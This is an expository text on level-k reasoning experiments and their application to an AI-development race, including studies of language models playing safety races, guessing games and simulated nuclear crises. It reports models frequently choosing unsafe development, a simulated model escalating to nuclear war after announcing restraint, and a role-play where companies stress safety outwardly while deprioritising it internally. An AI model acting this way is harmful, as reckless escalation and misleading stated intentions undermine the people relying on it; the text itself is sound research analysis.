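The subjects were economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. Some played one of two variations. In the first, a player who asked for 20 also got the bonus if the other asked for 11, which made 20 more attractive. In the second, every number below 20 guaranteed the same 17 shekels, so going below 19 cost nothing extra. The table gives the percentage of students who chose each number.

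| Number chosen | Level | Original game (108 students) | Possible bonus for 20 (72 students) | Same guarantee below 20 (53 students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| 19 | 1 | 12 | 47 | 40 |
| 18 | 2 | 30 | 22 | 21 |
| 17 | 3 | 32 | 10 | 9 |
| 11 to 16 | 4 to 9 | 20 | 7 | 16 |

In equilibrium, half of the players in the original game would ask for 15 or 16, but only 7% did. The students also explained their choices in writing. Almost all who chose 17, 18 or 19 described reasoning in steps, while those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed. Only one student described four steps, but an analyst who saw only the numbers might have put a fifth of the class at level 4 or above.

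Arad and Rubinstein randomly gave students one of two versions of a game, one of which made choosing 20 more attractive. Among students who chose 17, 18 or 19, the average level of reasoning was about 1.5 in that version and 2.3 in the other. Because assignment was random, lower ability does not explain the difference. Students probably expected more of their opponents to choose 20 when it was more attractive. A person's level in one game may therefore be a poor guide to their level in another.

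Ring games don't need an anchor. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and that of the next player round the ring, and one player has a dominant action. That player needs no beliefs about the others, and each player further back round the ring needs one more layer of beliefs about the others. The experimenter changes only the payoffs of the player with the dominant action and sees how far back round the ring behaviour changes. The method assumes that people don't respond to changes beyond the point where their reasoning stops.

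*Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) found that 93% of subjects were rational and 71% also believed that others were rational. A smaller share, 44%, also believed that others held this belief about others, and 22% went at least one step further. Each subject played eight games, so the classification doesn't rest on a single choice (*Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"*).

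To apply these percentages to the pause game, suppose developers reason as far as Kneeland's subjects did and pause whenever their reasoning doesn't force them to race. If nobody goes beyond third-order beliefs, developers race about 12% of the time. If the top 22% can reason without limit, the figure is 29%. We can't tell from the experiment which figure is closer, because it measures three steps of belief and the pause game needs up to 19.

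Even the first few steps of reasoning are hard to measure reliably. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can change the order of rationality a subject appears to have, and propose a new class of ring games to address this. The exact payoffs can matter too. Considerably more subjects appear to be at low orders when some best responses are in rows that contain zeros and have the lowest total payoff.

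### Limited ability or a low opinion of others

A low level in any of these games may reflect limited ability or a belief that the other players don't reason deeply. Arad and Rubinstein conclude that their students stopped because they didn't expect others to take more than two steps. But they also cite psychologists' evidence that most people can't follow a sentence with as many nested thoughts as level 4 requires, which points to limited ability. Arad and Rubinstein can't separate the two explanations with their data because they didn't vary the students' understanding or what the students knew about their opponents.

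In the experiment behind the formula min(b, m + 1), Alaoui and Penta did change what participants knew. They divided 120 students in Barcelona into two groups, either by field of study (sciences or humanities) or by score on a test of strategic reasoning. Everyone knew their own group and their opponent's. They played the 11–20 game with a small bonus for ties, which makes 11 the equilibrium choice. The bonus for undercutting was €1 or €4. The table shows the average number chosen, where a lower number means more steps of reasoning.

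| Group and bonus | Against own group | Against the other group | Against a number chosen within the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences or high score, €1 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Sciences or high score, €4 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| Humanities or low score, €1 | 16.9 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Humanities or low score, €4 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.5 |

In the last column, the subject played against a number that a member of the other group had picked when playing someone from their own group. This changes the subject's higher-order belief, because the opponent was no longer thinking about the subject's group.

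With the €1 bonus, students in the sciences or high-score group took fewer steps against the other group, although the difference between the first two columns is only weakly significant. The results with the €4 bonus showed no clear pattern. Raising the bonus had a stronger effect, increasing the number of steps in every comparison.

The group that both sides regarded as less sophisticated chose lower numbers throughout, as if it reasoned more deeply. This may reflect what its members expected of their opponents, but guessing could have the same effect, because random choices average 15.5. Either way, the groups' average levels are not a reliable guide to their ability. Deeper play also did not always earn more. The equilibrium choice of 11 earned the least in nearly every version, and the best choice was usually 17 or 18.

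In the working paper *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (2017), later published with Katharina Janezic as a co-author, Alaoui and Penta used a tutorial to separate students' own reasoning ability from their beliefs about how deeply others reason. They taught 80 of the original students why infinitely sophisticated players would choose 11, then had them play against opponents who hadn't seen the tutorial. If only a low opinion of others had kept a student from reasoning further, the tutorial should not change that student's choice.

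Against opponents from their own group, science or high-scoring students lowered their number by 0.71 on average, and humanities or low-scoring students lowered theirs by 0.85, so ability had limited at least some of them. Humanities and low-scoring students lowered their number by 1.92 against the supposedly stronger group, while science and high-scoring students didn't change theirs significantly against the supposedly weaker one. Another 60 students, who didn't know their opponents' group, didn't change their numbers significantly either.

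Limited ability seems to matter mainly when people expect a strong opponent. Otherwise, they stop at the level that beats the opponent they have in mind. The tutorial's mention of 11 is a weaker explanation for the shift towards that number, because it should also have moved the 60 students without group labels.

This seems to conflict with Friedenberg and Kneeland's finding that most departures from common belief in rationality weren't due to limited ability, but the two teams define ability differently. Friedenberg and Kneeland count any response to a change in payoffs, rational or not, as showing ability. Alaoui and Penta use a stricter test, counting only the steps of best response that a player can conceive of.

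Changing the stakes raises a similar problem, because a larger bonus for both players might make a subject think harder or expect the opponent to think harder. Alaoui and Penta therefore gave some subjects the large bonus but had them play against a number someone else had chosen when both players' bonuses were small. Among the 60 unlabelled students, raising only the subject's own bonus lowered the chosen number, though the effect just missed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.054). Raising the opponent's bonus as well lowered it by another 0.55 (p = 0.023), which suggests that people consider how much incentive their opponents have to think.

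Ring games offer another way to approach the question in the title of Jin (2021), *Does level-k behavior imply level-k thinking?* Suppose player 1's payoff depends on player 2's choice, player 2's on player 3's, and player 3 has a dominant action. When all three choose at once, player 1 has to believe that player 2 believes player 3 is rational. If player 2 sees player 3's choice first, player 1 no longer needs that belief but still has to work through the same best responses. A subject in player 1's role who goes wrong only when everyone chooses at once probably has a low opinion of player 2's reasoning. One who goes wrong in both versions may be unable to reason that far, or may doubt that player 3 is rational.

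Disagreement about who reasons more deeply can make coordination harder. Alaoui and Penta describe theoretical work in which unequal ability helps players coordinate in a one-off game, as long as they agree on who is more sophisticated. The deeper reasoner can then work out where the other will stop reasoning and choose accordingly. Two developers that each consider themselves the better strategist would lack this agreement.

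### People in an AI race

None of these games looks much like AI development. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) came closer in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where each participant ran a company and competed against one other. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same race.

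In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. They each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each won 50 in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

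These rules make a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright but has a 10% chance of losing everything, and their expected earnings rise to about 99 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in their preregistration that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no clear difference, with people choosing Unsafe about 56% of the time in both cases. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The researchers later added a 10% condition, in which Unsafe choices rose to 64%. This increase was only just significant in the main sample.

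The other findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. In one of their models, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The effect was weaker in the type of model they had preregistered and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence on falling behind is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. In the full model, participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often in rounds after both players had chosen Safe, but this difference was significant only after accounting for their first choice. In a simpler model, participants who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that all these results are associations and may not be causal.

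The experiment didn't measure depth of reasoning, and the paper makes no claim about it. A participant who copies the opponent's last move may be retaliating, or may have raised their estimate of P, the probability that the rival will race. They may also be following a habit that involves no reasoning about the opponent. Labelling these participants "level 1" would add an interpretation that the data don't support. The result is still useful for modelling long races, because it suggests starting from the rival's last move. It is less useful for modelling a first decision to join a pause, when there is no last move to copy.

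### From students to governments and laboratories

Unlike these subjects, a government or an AI company decides in a group, takes advice, knows who its rivals are, and has far more at stake than a few euros. The experiments support some cautious guesses about how each difference might change the result.

Expert advice resembles Alaoui and Penta's tutorial in that it can show a minister where a chain of reasoning leads. It won't change the minister's choice, though, if the limit was a low opinion of the rival's reasoning, which only new evidence about the rival could correct. Group discussion may work the same way, since one member who sees the argument can explain it to the rest. But a group that shares a mistaken view of its rival could still reason carefully and choose the wrong action.

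Higher stakes probably lead people to reason more steps, but the size of the effect is unknown. Raising the bonus from €1 to €4 moved average choices by 0.5 to 1.4 steps, but that result does not justify extrapolating to decisions worth billions. In the two-player pause game, any effect of higher stakes on the anchor could matter more than an extra step or two.

Professional experience may also matter. Açıkgöz, Dubois and colleagues (2024) found that financial professionals and students reason to different depths in the 11–20 game. This is a good reason to check levels measured in students before applying them to executives, even in the same game.

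Role-playing exercises are closer to the real setting but measure less. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one called Intelligence Rising, in which players act as government leaders and company executives. The companies generally end up racing, and they often emphasise safety to governments while giving it less priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes resort to military action. But the exercise doesn't measure how many steps of reasoning the players use, or whether they race because of the payoffs or because of what they expect from one another.

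For the pause game, asking decision-makers directly for P may be more useful than estimating their level, because at a given cost, P alone determines the choice. The interviewer could ask how likely a named rival is to release early, why, and what the rival expects in return. The reasons would help reveal the anchor, as the Tel Aviv students' written explanations did. The interviewer should also present a few cases where the rival's probability of racing is given, because a stated P predicts behaviour only if the person acts on it. Executives may have reasons to misreport their views of a competitor, so their answers would need to be checked against internal plans and past decisions.

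## Measuring AI models as players

Researchers can ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to play the same game a thousand times, which they can't ask of a company's board. Models may also take part in the real decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI might support judgement in a crisis. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) studies models as agents to which people delegate strategic choices.

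These uses require different qualities. A model that stands in for people in a simulation should make the mistakes people make and vary as much as they do. A model that advises a developer should forecast the rival accurately. If it negotiates for the developer, it must also act on its forecast without becoming so predictable that a rival can exploit it. Foster points out that everyone who delegates to the same model may inherit the same biases. Rivals that use the same model would tend to make the same choice, so an analyst couldn't treat their choices as independent.

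### Designing the test

A model can return a plausible move without following the game at all. To rule this out, a tester should:

1. Check that the model can state the rules, keep track of play and calculate payoffs.
2. Repeat each question with different wording, action labels and order of options.
3. Change only the description of the opponent, for example from an ordinary person to an expert or a copy of the same model.
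4. Ask for a forecast of the opponent's action before asking for the model's own action, and score the two separately.

Asking a model for a forecast can change how it acts. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work in which models coordinated better and scored higher when they first predicted the other player's move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models favour whichever action is labelled A, and that this bias shrinks considerably when the prompt states the model's beliefs about its opponent. Some trials should therefore omit the request for a forecast, to show how the model acts without it.

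The choice of game also matters. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, warn that the famous games and their solutions probably appeared in models' training data. In many of these games, different levels of reasoning also lead to the same action. For example, in a simple version of one negotiation game, a level-2 player claims the same items as a level-0 player.

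The pause game has this weakness if the model only chooses between racing and pausing. A tester could instead state that level 0 never races and ask for the cost below which the model would race. That threshold is different at every level up to 20.

### Whether the model follows the game

Pham and colleagues used the repeated AI race that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with people. Before interpreting any play, they audited a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by scoring 685 of its answers to questions about the game.

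| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Scoring the end of the race | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state | 37.0% |
| Working out how the state changes | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

A model that knows the rules but can't update the score doesn't know whether it is ahead, so its moves after falling behind are weak evidence about its strategy. Accuracy was 75.6% when the prompt included a verified calculation and 52.1% when it didn't. Help with arithmetic may also change how the model plays. The rate of unsafe choices was 60.8% when a card set out the immediate consequences of each action and 52.0% without the card, although the confidence intervals overlap.

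The researchers also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, and presented the same game through several stories. When P meant Safe, play differed from an abstract version of the game in six comparisons, but when Q meant Safe, the story made no difference. The choice of letters shouldn't matter, and Pham and colleagues don't treat this as firm evidence that it does. They alternated the two codes between repetitions instead of testing both under matched conditions, so the effect of the letters can't be separated from differences between repetitions. The model also failed the comprehension check for this version, updating the state correctly only 12.5% of the time.

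Foster offers a better template for testing labels. Each question has 12 versions, which vary the letters, the action each letter stands for and the order of the actions. The six models played matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. They include Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are newer than the models in the depth experiments below.

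With symmetric prizes, when their goal was to match, the three models just named each picked whichever action was listed first in at least 348 of 360 replies. Reordering the list made them appear to choose each action half the time.

Foster then quadrupled one of the matching player's prizes. In equilibrium that player should still choose each action half the time, just as a larger fine leaves the violation rate unchanged in the inspection game. All six models chose the action with the larger prize at least 95% of the time, as 96% of people had done in an earlier experiment. A level-1 player that expected its opponent to play randomly would do this, but so would a player that chose the biggest prize without thinking about its opponent. Foster doesn't estimate the models' depth of reasoning.

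This habit would be a serious fault in a model that scheduled inspections, because a developer could learn where inspections would take place. None of the models reliably followed even stated probabilities without a tool that supplied random numbers. With the tool, they followed stated probabilities closely, but most still chose exploitable ones when they had to set the probabilities themselves.

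### Models in the AI race

Pham and colleagues compared seven models with the people in the original experiment. The table shows the rate of unsafe choices over the first five rounds and roughly groups players by their behavior over the race.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 77.5% | 20.8% | 1.7% |
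| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 51.7% | 33.3% | 15.0% |
| People | 56% | 39.0% | 49.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 1.7% | 78.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 0% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average but is a poor substitute for people. In a statistical model that predicts each choice from the state of the race, the opponent's previous action accounts for 48% of the weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

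The figure of 43% for Claude Opus 5 comes from the model's response to risk, although it looks like a human tendency to respond to the opponent. The model chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent was a copy that did the same, so the opponent's last move reflected the level of risk.

The models also used a narrower range of strategies than people did. A finer analysis found eleven common patterns of play, and people used all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's races and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into two of these patterns. Simulating every developer with copies of one model therefore leaves out the mixture of types that can decide whether a race starts.

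Giving the copies different personalities doesn't solve this problem. When the prompt described a company's executive as highly tolerant of risk rather than highly averse to it, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. An author who tells one model to play a reckless leader and another a cautious one therefore largely determines the result in advance.

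Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested. The audited Qwen model isn't one of the seven in the table, so the audit doesn't show whether those seven could keep track of the race. The study also doesn't estimate anyone's depth of reasoning.

### How many steps models can take

Zhang and Sarkar tested reasoning depth directly by having four models play opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level, which tested only whether the model could carry out the right number of reasoning steps. In the other, the model saw 30 of the opponent's past moves instead, which also tested whether it could judge how deeply the opponent reasoned.

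Three of the games were altered versions of well-known ones. In the fourth, five players in a ring each choose a number from 1 to 20. They earn a bonus for choosing exactly 3 less than the neighbour on their left, or a smaller bonus for choosing exactly 7 more than the neighbour on their right. If level 0 chooses 20, the next levels choose 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model can't succeed by always subtracting the same amount.

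The table shows how often the models played at exactly the right level. In the last column, the opponents' past moves contained few random errors.

| Game | Level described: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Level described: DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B | Level inferred: all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered 11–20 game | 49.0% | 88.5–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54.0% | 87.5–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
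| Dividing a sum by simultaneous demands | 49.0% | 83.5–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five-player ring | 41.1% | 71.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |

Given a description of the opponent, most of these models could carry out up to ten steps of reasoning, far more than most people manage in similar games. When they failed, they had usually worked out each best response correctly but taken the wrong number of steps.

Beyond level 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to stop one step short. The prompts also changed at that point, from describing the opponent's thinking in words to naming its level, so the model may have misread the number rather than reached a limit.

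Inferring the level was much harder in two of the games. Against a level-0 opponent, the models often identified its behaviour correctly but then reasoned several steps too far. Against a level-9 opponent, they identified its behaviour almost exactly but fell back on the level-0 action in 64 of 80 trials, so an analyst who saw only that action would have classified them as level 0.

Familiar games give less reliable estimates. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes guess two-thirds of the average guess. Each model's guesses clustered on one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several levels. The largest model always guessed about 44.4, which is two steps from an anchor of 100 but less than one step from the usual anchor of 50. The model with 3 billion parameters guessed about 44.5 at one numerical precision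 and 0.9 at a lower one. Converting those guesses into levels would suggest that compressing the model made it reason far more deeply.

The estimation method can also limit the depth of reasoning a study detects. *CHBench* (2025) fits level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to language models' choices but allows only levels 0 to 3, so it can't identify a language model that takes ten steps of reasoning.

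### What models expect of people and of one another

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to guess two-thirds of the average against people, against other AI models and against AI models "like you". Among 21 of them, the median guess was 20 against people and 0 against either kind of AI. Under Alaoui and Penta's min(b, m + 1), the guess of 20 reflects what the models expected of people rather than the limit of their own ability, since a model already at its limit would not have guessed lower against stronger opponents. However, 0 is the game's well-known solution, so a model could recall it without reasoning, which weakens this evidence.

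Three of the older models each gave a single answer to all three questions (50 for one model, 33 for another and 22 for the third), so their guesses could reflect either their ability or their expectations.

These results suggest that models slightly overestimate how deeply people reason. A guess of 20 is right if everyone else averages 30. In the classic experiment that Teo uses as a benchmark, people averaged 36.7, which makes the best guess about 24. The 21 models' guesses therefore fit opponents who reason roughly half a step further than those subjects did.

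Teo also cites Alekseenko and colleagues, who found that models guessed around 18 where people guessed around 37. A model that understood its human opponents perfectly would still guess well below them, so most of that gap isn't an error.

The models also overestimated how deeply other models reason. When the 21 models played against other AI models, their guesses averaged 5.4, so the best guess was about 3.6, not 0.

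People make a similar assumption. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* found that subjects chose lower numbers against language models than against people, mainly because more of them chose 0. Those subjects cited the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, their willingness to cooperate. If one of them faced a typical model from Kim's experiment, the subject would expect the model to choose 0, but the model would choose 20 against an opponent identified as human.

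Kim interprets the pattern as self-awareness. The data show only that the models respond to how the prompt describes their opponents. The wording "like you" lowered guesses by an average of just 1.15 compared with "other AI models".

The same sensitivity could have large effects in the pause game. Suppose a developer with a cost of 0.5 consults a model that predicts that people reason two steps and AI systems reason without limit. The model estimates P at 10% and recommends a pause if told that people run the rival company, but estimates P at 100% and recommends a race if told that the rival follows an AI adviser. Two developers that had each planned to pause could therefore both race after each learns that the other has bought an adviser. This example is invented, and Kim tested only the guessing game.

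### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

Payne tested forecasts in a setting closer to international politics. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next action, announced an intention and chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Neither model saw the other's current move before choosing.

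The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. They saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but Payne scored each one between −95 and 1,000.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Average size of error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
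| Average of actual minus forecast, in points | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Average error when the forecast was too low, in points | 172 | 135 | 179 |

The last two rows give Payne's measures of misperception in points on the scale, not percentages. A positive number in the fourth row means that a model usually expected too little aggression.

The percentages are easy to misread because Payne labels a forecast "exact" if it is within 50 points of the opponent's action, even if it names the wrong action. Scores are close together at the low end of the scale, so a model that forecast limited air strikes (60) counts as accurate when the opponent chose all-out conventional war (100). They are far apart at the high end, where a model that forecast a nuclear test (250) doesn't count as accurate if the opponent chose the next action up, a nuclear threat (350). Neither percentage measures how deeply a model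 reasons or how deeply it thinks its opponent reasons.

When GPT-5.2 guessed too low, its average error was smaller than Claude's or Gemini's, but it guessed too low more often. Half the sum of its average error and average bias gives an average shortfall of 70 points across all forecasts. If the last row covers every forecast that was too low, dividing 70 by the 135-point average error in that row implies that GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponent about 52% of the time. The same calculation gives 23% for Claude and 26% for Gemini.

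Some of the errors were unavoidable because any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made it more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

The worst forecasts came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of its games with deadlines, where it escalated much further. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into full nuclear war. This looks more like a mistake about payoffs than about depth of reasoning, since Gemini failed to allow for how much the approaching deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to lose.

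Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for strong statistical conclusions and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. No people played, so the games don't show whether officials would forecast better than the models. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the scale, even when losing. An analyst who wants to simulate a negotiated pause with these models would first have to find out whether they ever make concessions.

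### From forecast to action

A model can play well and still forecast its opponent's actions poorly. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), training that raised a model's payoffs against an opponent also improved its forecasts of that opponent's actions, but the forecasts were still less accurate than guessing the same probability every time.

A model may also fail to act on what it says it believes. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares models' stated beliefs with their actions in card and board games with hidden information. Qwen and Mistral models acted in line with their stated beliefs somewhat more often than chance, but an OLMo model didn't. The models stated each belief after acting, and the experiment didn't test the reverse order.

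In the pause game, a tester can check this link by asking the model for P and then for its recommendation at a range of costs. If the model acts on its forecast, its advice will switch from racing to pausing as the cost rises past 0.05 + P. A model that puts P at 10% but recommends racing at a cost of 0.5 has either miscalculated or ignored its forecast, and correcting its view of the rival won't fix its advice.

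## Checking whether experience corrects a wrong belief

A wrong belief about depth does less harm if players correct it after watching one another. Suppose a developer in the pause game knows how costs are distributed and thinks its rivals are at level 1, where players race 5% of the time, but allows that they might be at level 3, where players race 15% of the time. If the rivals are at level 3, ten observed decisions typically favour that possibility over level 1 by only 2 to 1, but 50 favour it by 33 to 1. In Ho, Park and Su's *A Bayesian level-k model in N-person games*, higher-level players learn in this way, updating their beliefs about opponents' levels and changing their own level of play in response.

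Experience can't correct a wrong belief if the player never takes the action that would expose the mistake. It may also fail to correct it if the player never considers the true explanation.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in equilibrium. The beliefs can be wrong about what would have happened if players had acted differently. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) points out that a player may be mistaken about how its opponents would respond to a deviation.

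For example, in the race that firms can stop, suppose both firms are rational but each is certain that the other is a committed racer. Both race until disaster strikes, so each sees the other behave as it predicted. With an average detection delay of two years, either would gain by stopping first, but neither discovers this because only a stop would reveal how the other responds.

### The least wrong explanation

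A player may see plenty of evidence and still lack the right explanation for it. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, assume that such a player settles on whichever of its explanations fits best. Each explanation θ gives a probability Q_θ(y|x) to every consequence y of the player's action x. The true probability, Q(y|x), depends on what the other players do. If the player chooses x with probability σ(x), and we leave out private signals for simplicity, the misfit of θ is the weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence

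K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) Σ_y Q(y|x) ln[Q(y|x)/Q_θ(y|x)].

K is zero if θ predicts correctly after every action the player takes, and positive otherwise. A Berk-Nash equilibrium meets two conditions:

1. Each player's strategy is optimal given its belief.
2. Each player's belief gives weight only to the explanations with the smallest K.

Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. Nash equilibrium replaces the second condition with the requirement that beliefs are correct. Actions the player never takes have no weight in K, so evidence does not restrict beliefs about their consequences. Self-confirming equilibrium is therefore a special case in which the player's explanations include the true one.

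If the only consequence is whether a rival races, with true probability r and predicted probability s, then

K = r ln(r/s) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − s)).

Suppose a developer knows the costs but thinks its rivals are either all at level 1 or all at level 5, when they are really at level 3. Rivals would race 5% of the time at level 1 and 25% at level 5. The true rate is 15%, so both predictions are off by 10 percentage points. But K is lower for level 5 (0.030) than for level 1 (0.070), so the developer eventually becomes almost certain that its rivals are at level 5. It then races at costs below 0.30 instead of below 0.20, and further evidence makes it more confident in the wrong belief.

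### When beliefs settle

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players' behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews whether it converges. With one decision-maker and finitely many actions and consequences, play will very probably settle on a given action from any starting belief close to the best fit if and only if that action is the only best response to every belief that best fits the data the action produces.

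Beliefs may never settle if two explanations fit equally well. If rivals race half the time and a developer considers only rates of 25% and 75%, it will forever swing between being nearly certain of one rate and nearly certain of the other. Actions can also keep changing. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist with a mistaken model of demand can charge 2 or 10. Sales at either price make the other price look more profitable, so the monopolist never settles on one. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, it charges 10 one time in 36.

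In the pause game, learning can correct beliefs and make the outcome worse. Suppose many developers play repeatedly, with new partners and new costs each time. They start at level 3 and see the overall racing rate after every round. If each expects the last round's rate to continue, racing rises by 5 percentage points a round, and everyone races from round 18. By then their beliefs about one another are correct, and they are all racing, as equilibrium predicts. If they instead expect the average of all past rounds, 41% race after 100 rounds, and it takes more than 13 million rounds for everyone to race. Under both rules, developers treat the others' behaviour as fixed while it is still changing. Esponda and Pouzo note that this error is common to learning of this kind.

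### Wrong about the world or about another's view of it

*Misspecified Bayesian Learning by Strategic Players* (Murooka and Yamamoto, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In first-order misspecification, a player is wrong about the world, but everyone knows what everyone else believes about it. In higher-order misspecification, a player is wrong about another player's view of the world.

Whether the other player knows about a bias can reverse the bias's effect. If Alice and Bob work on a joint project, Bob's overconfidence may raise his payoff if Alice knows he is overconfident and lower it if she doesn't. This knowledge also affects whether beliefs converge. With first-order misspecification, beliefs converge to a steady state if it is the only one and meets some regularity conditions, and if every pattern of play has a single best-fitting explanation. If each player wrongly assumes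 that the other shares its view, Murooka and Yamamoto also require that neither player's long-run belief respond too strongly to the other's.

*Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others* (Murooka and Yamamoto, 2025) shows how badly learning can go without such a condition. Two partners each choose how much to shirk, without seeing the other's choice. Shirking by x₁ and x₂ lowers their joint output by θ(x₁ + x₂) on average. The true θ is 0.8, but the partners know only that it lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Each does best to shirk by 1 minus its estimate of θ. The partners also have slightly different views of the team's ability, and each assumes the other shares its view.

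Suppose the two partners' estimates of θ have drifted to 0.78 and 0.82, ignoring their small disagreement about ability. They shirk by 0.22 and 0.18, which lowers output by 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. The first partner thinks both shirked by 0.22, so it infers that θ is 0.32/0.44, or 0.73. The second thinks both shirked by 0.18, so it infers that θ is 0.32/0.36, or 0.89. Their estimates differed by 0.04, but the values they infer from output differ by 0.16, which pushes their estimates further apart.

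Murooka and Yamamoto prove that even a tiny difference in the partners' views of the team's ability makes their estimates of θ converge to opposite limits, 0.7 and 0.9, with probability one. If those views are common knowledge, the same small difference leaves both partners close to the truth. In an August 2026 revision, they state the general result for "a class of games", in which an arbitrarily small bias reduces the probability of approximately correct learning to zero.

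It is less certain that the partners would stay at those limits. At 0.7 and 0.9, the first partner expects shirking to cause a loss of 0.42 and the second expects 0.18, but the actual loss is 0.32. Murooka and Yamamoto accept that partners who are surprised so persistently might revise their models.

These players work out a full equilibrium in every period, so the result is about misjudging another player's view of the world, not how deeply that player reasons. It could apply to two developers whose hidden safety shortcuts damage a reputation they share. Telling each other their views would help them, but openness doesn't always reduce errors. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) studies a society that assesses an agent's work. It finds that when the initial error is small, beliefs in the least distorted equilibrium are further from the truth if the players know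 each other's views than if they are unsure of them.

### Fear or hostility

In the pause game, a developer can mistake a rival's fear for hostility and never see evidence against that belief. Suppose an observer has watched many level-3 developers make their first decision, and 15% of them raced. Only the 5% with costs below 0.05 are hostile, meaning they would race even if they were sure their rival would not. The other 10% raced because they thought a rival might.

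The observer mistakes the developers for level-1 players, who expect restraint and so have nothing to fear. It can therefore explain a race only by assuming that the developer's cost was below 0.05. To fit the record, it raises its estimate of the share of hostile developers from 5% to 15%. K is then exactly zero, and the observer's forecast of how often rivals race is perfect.

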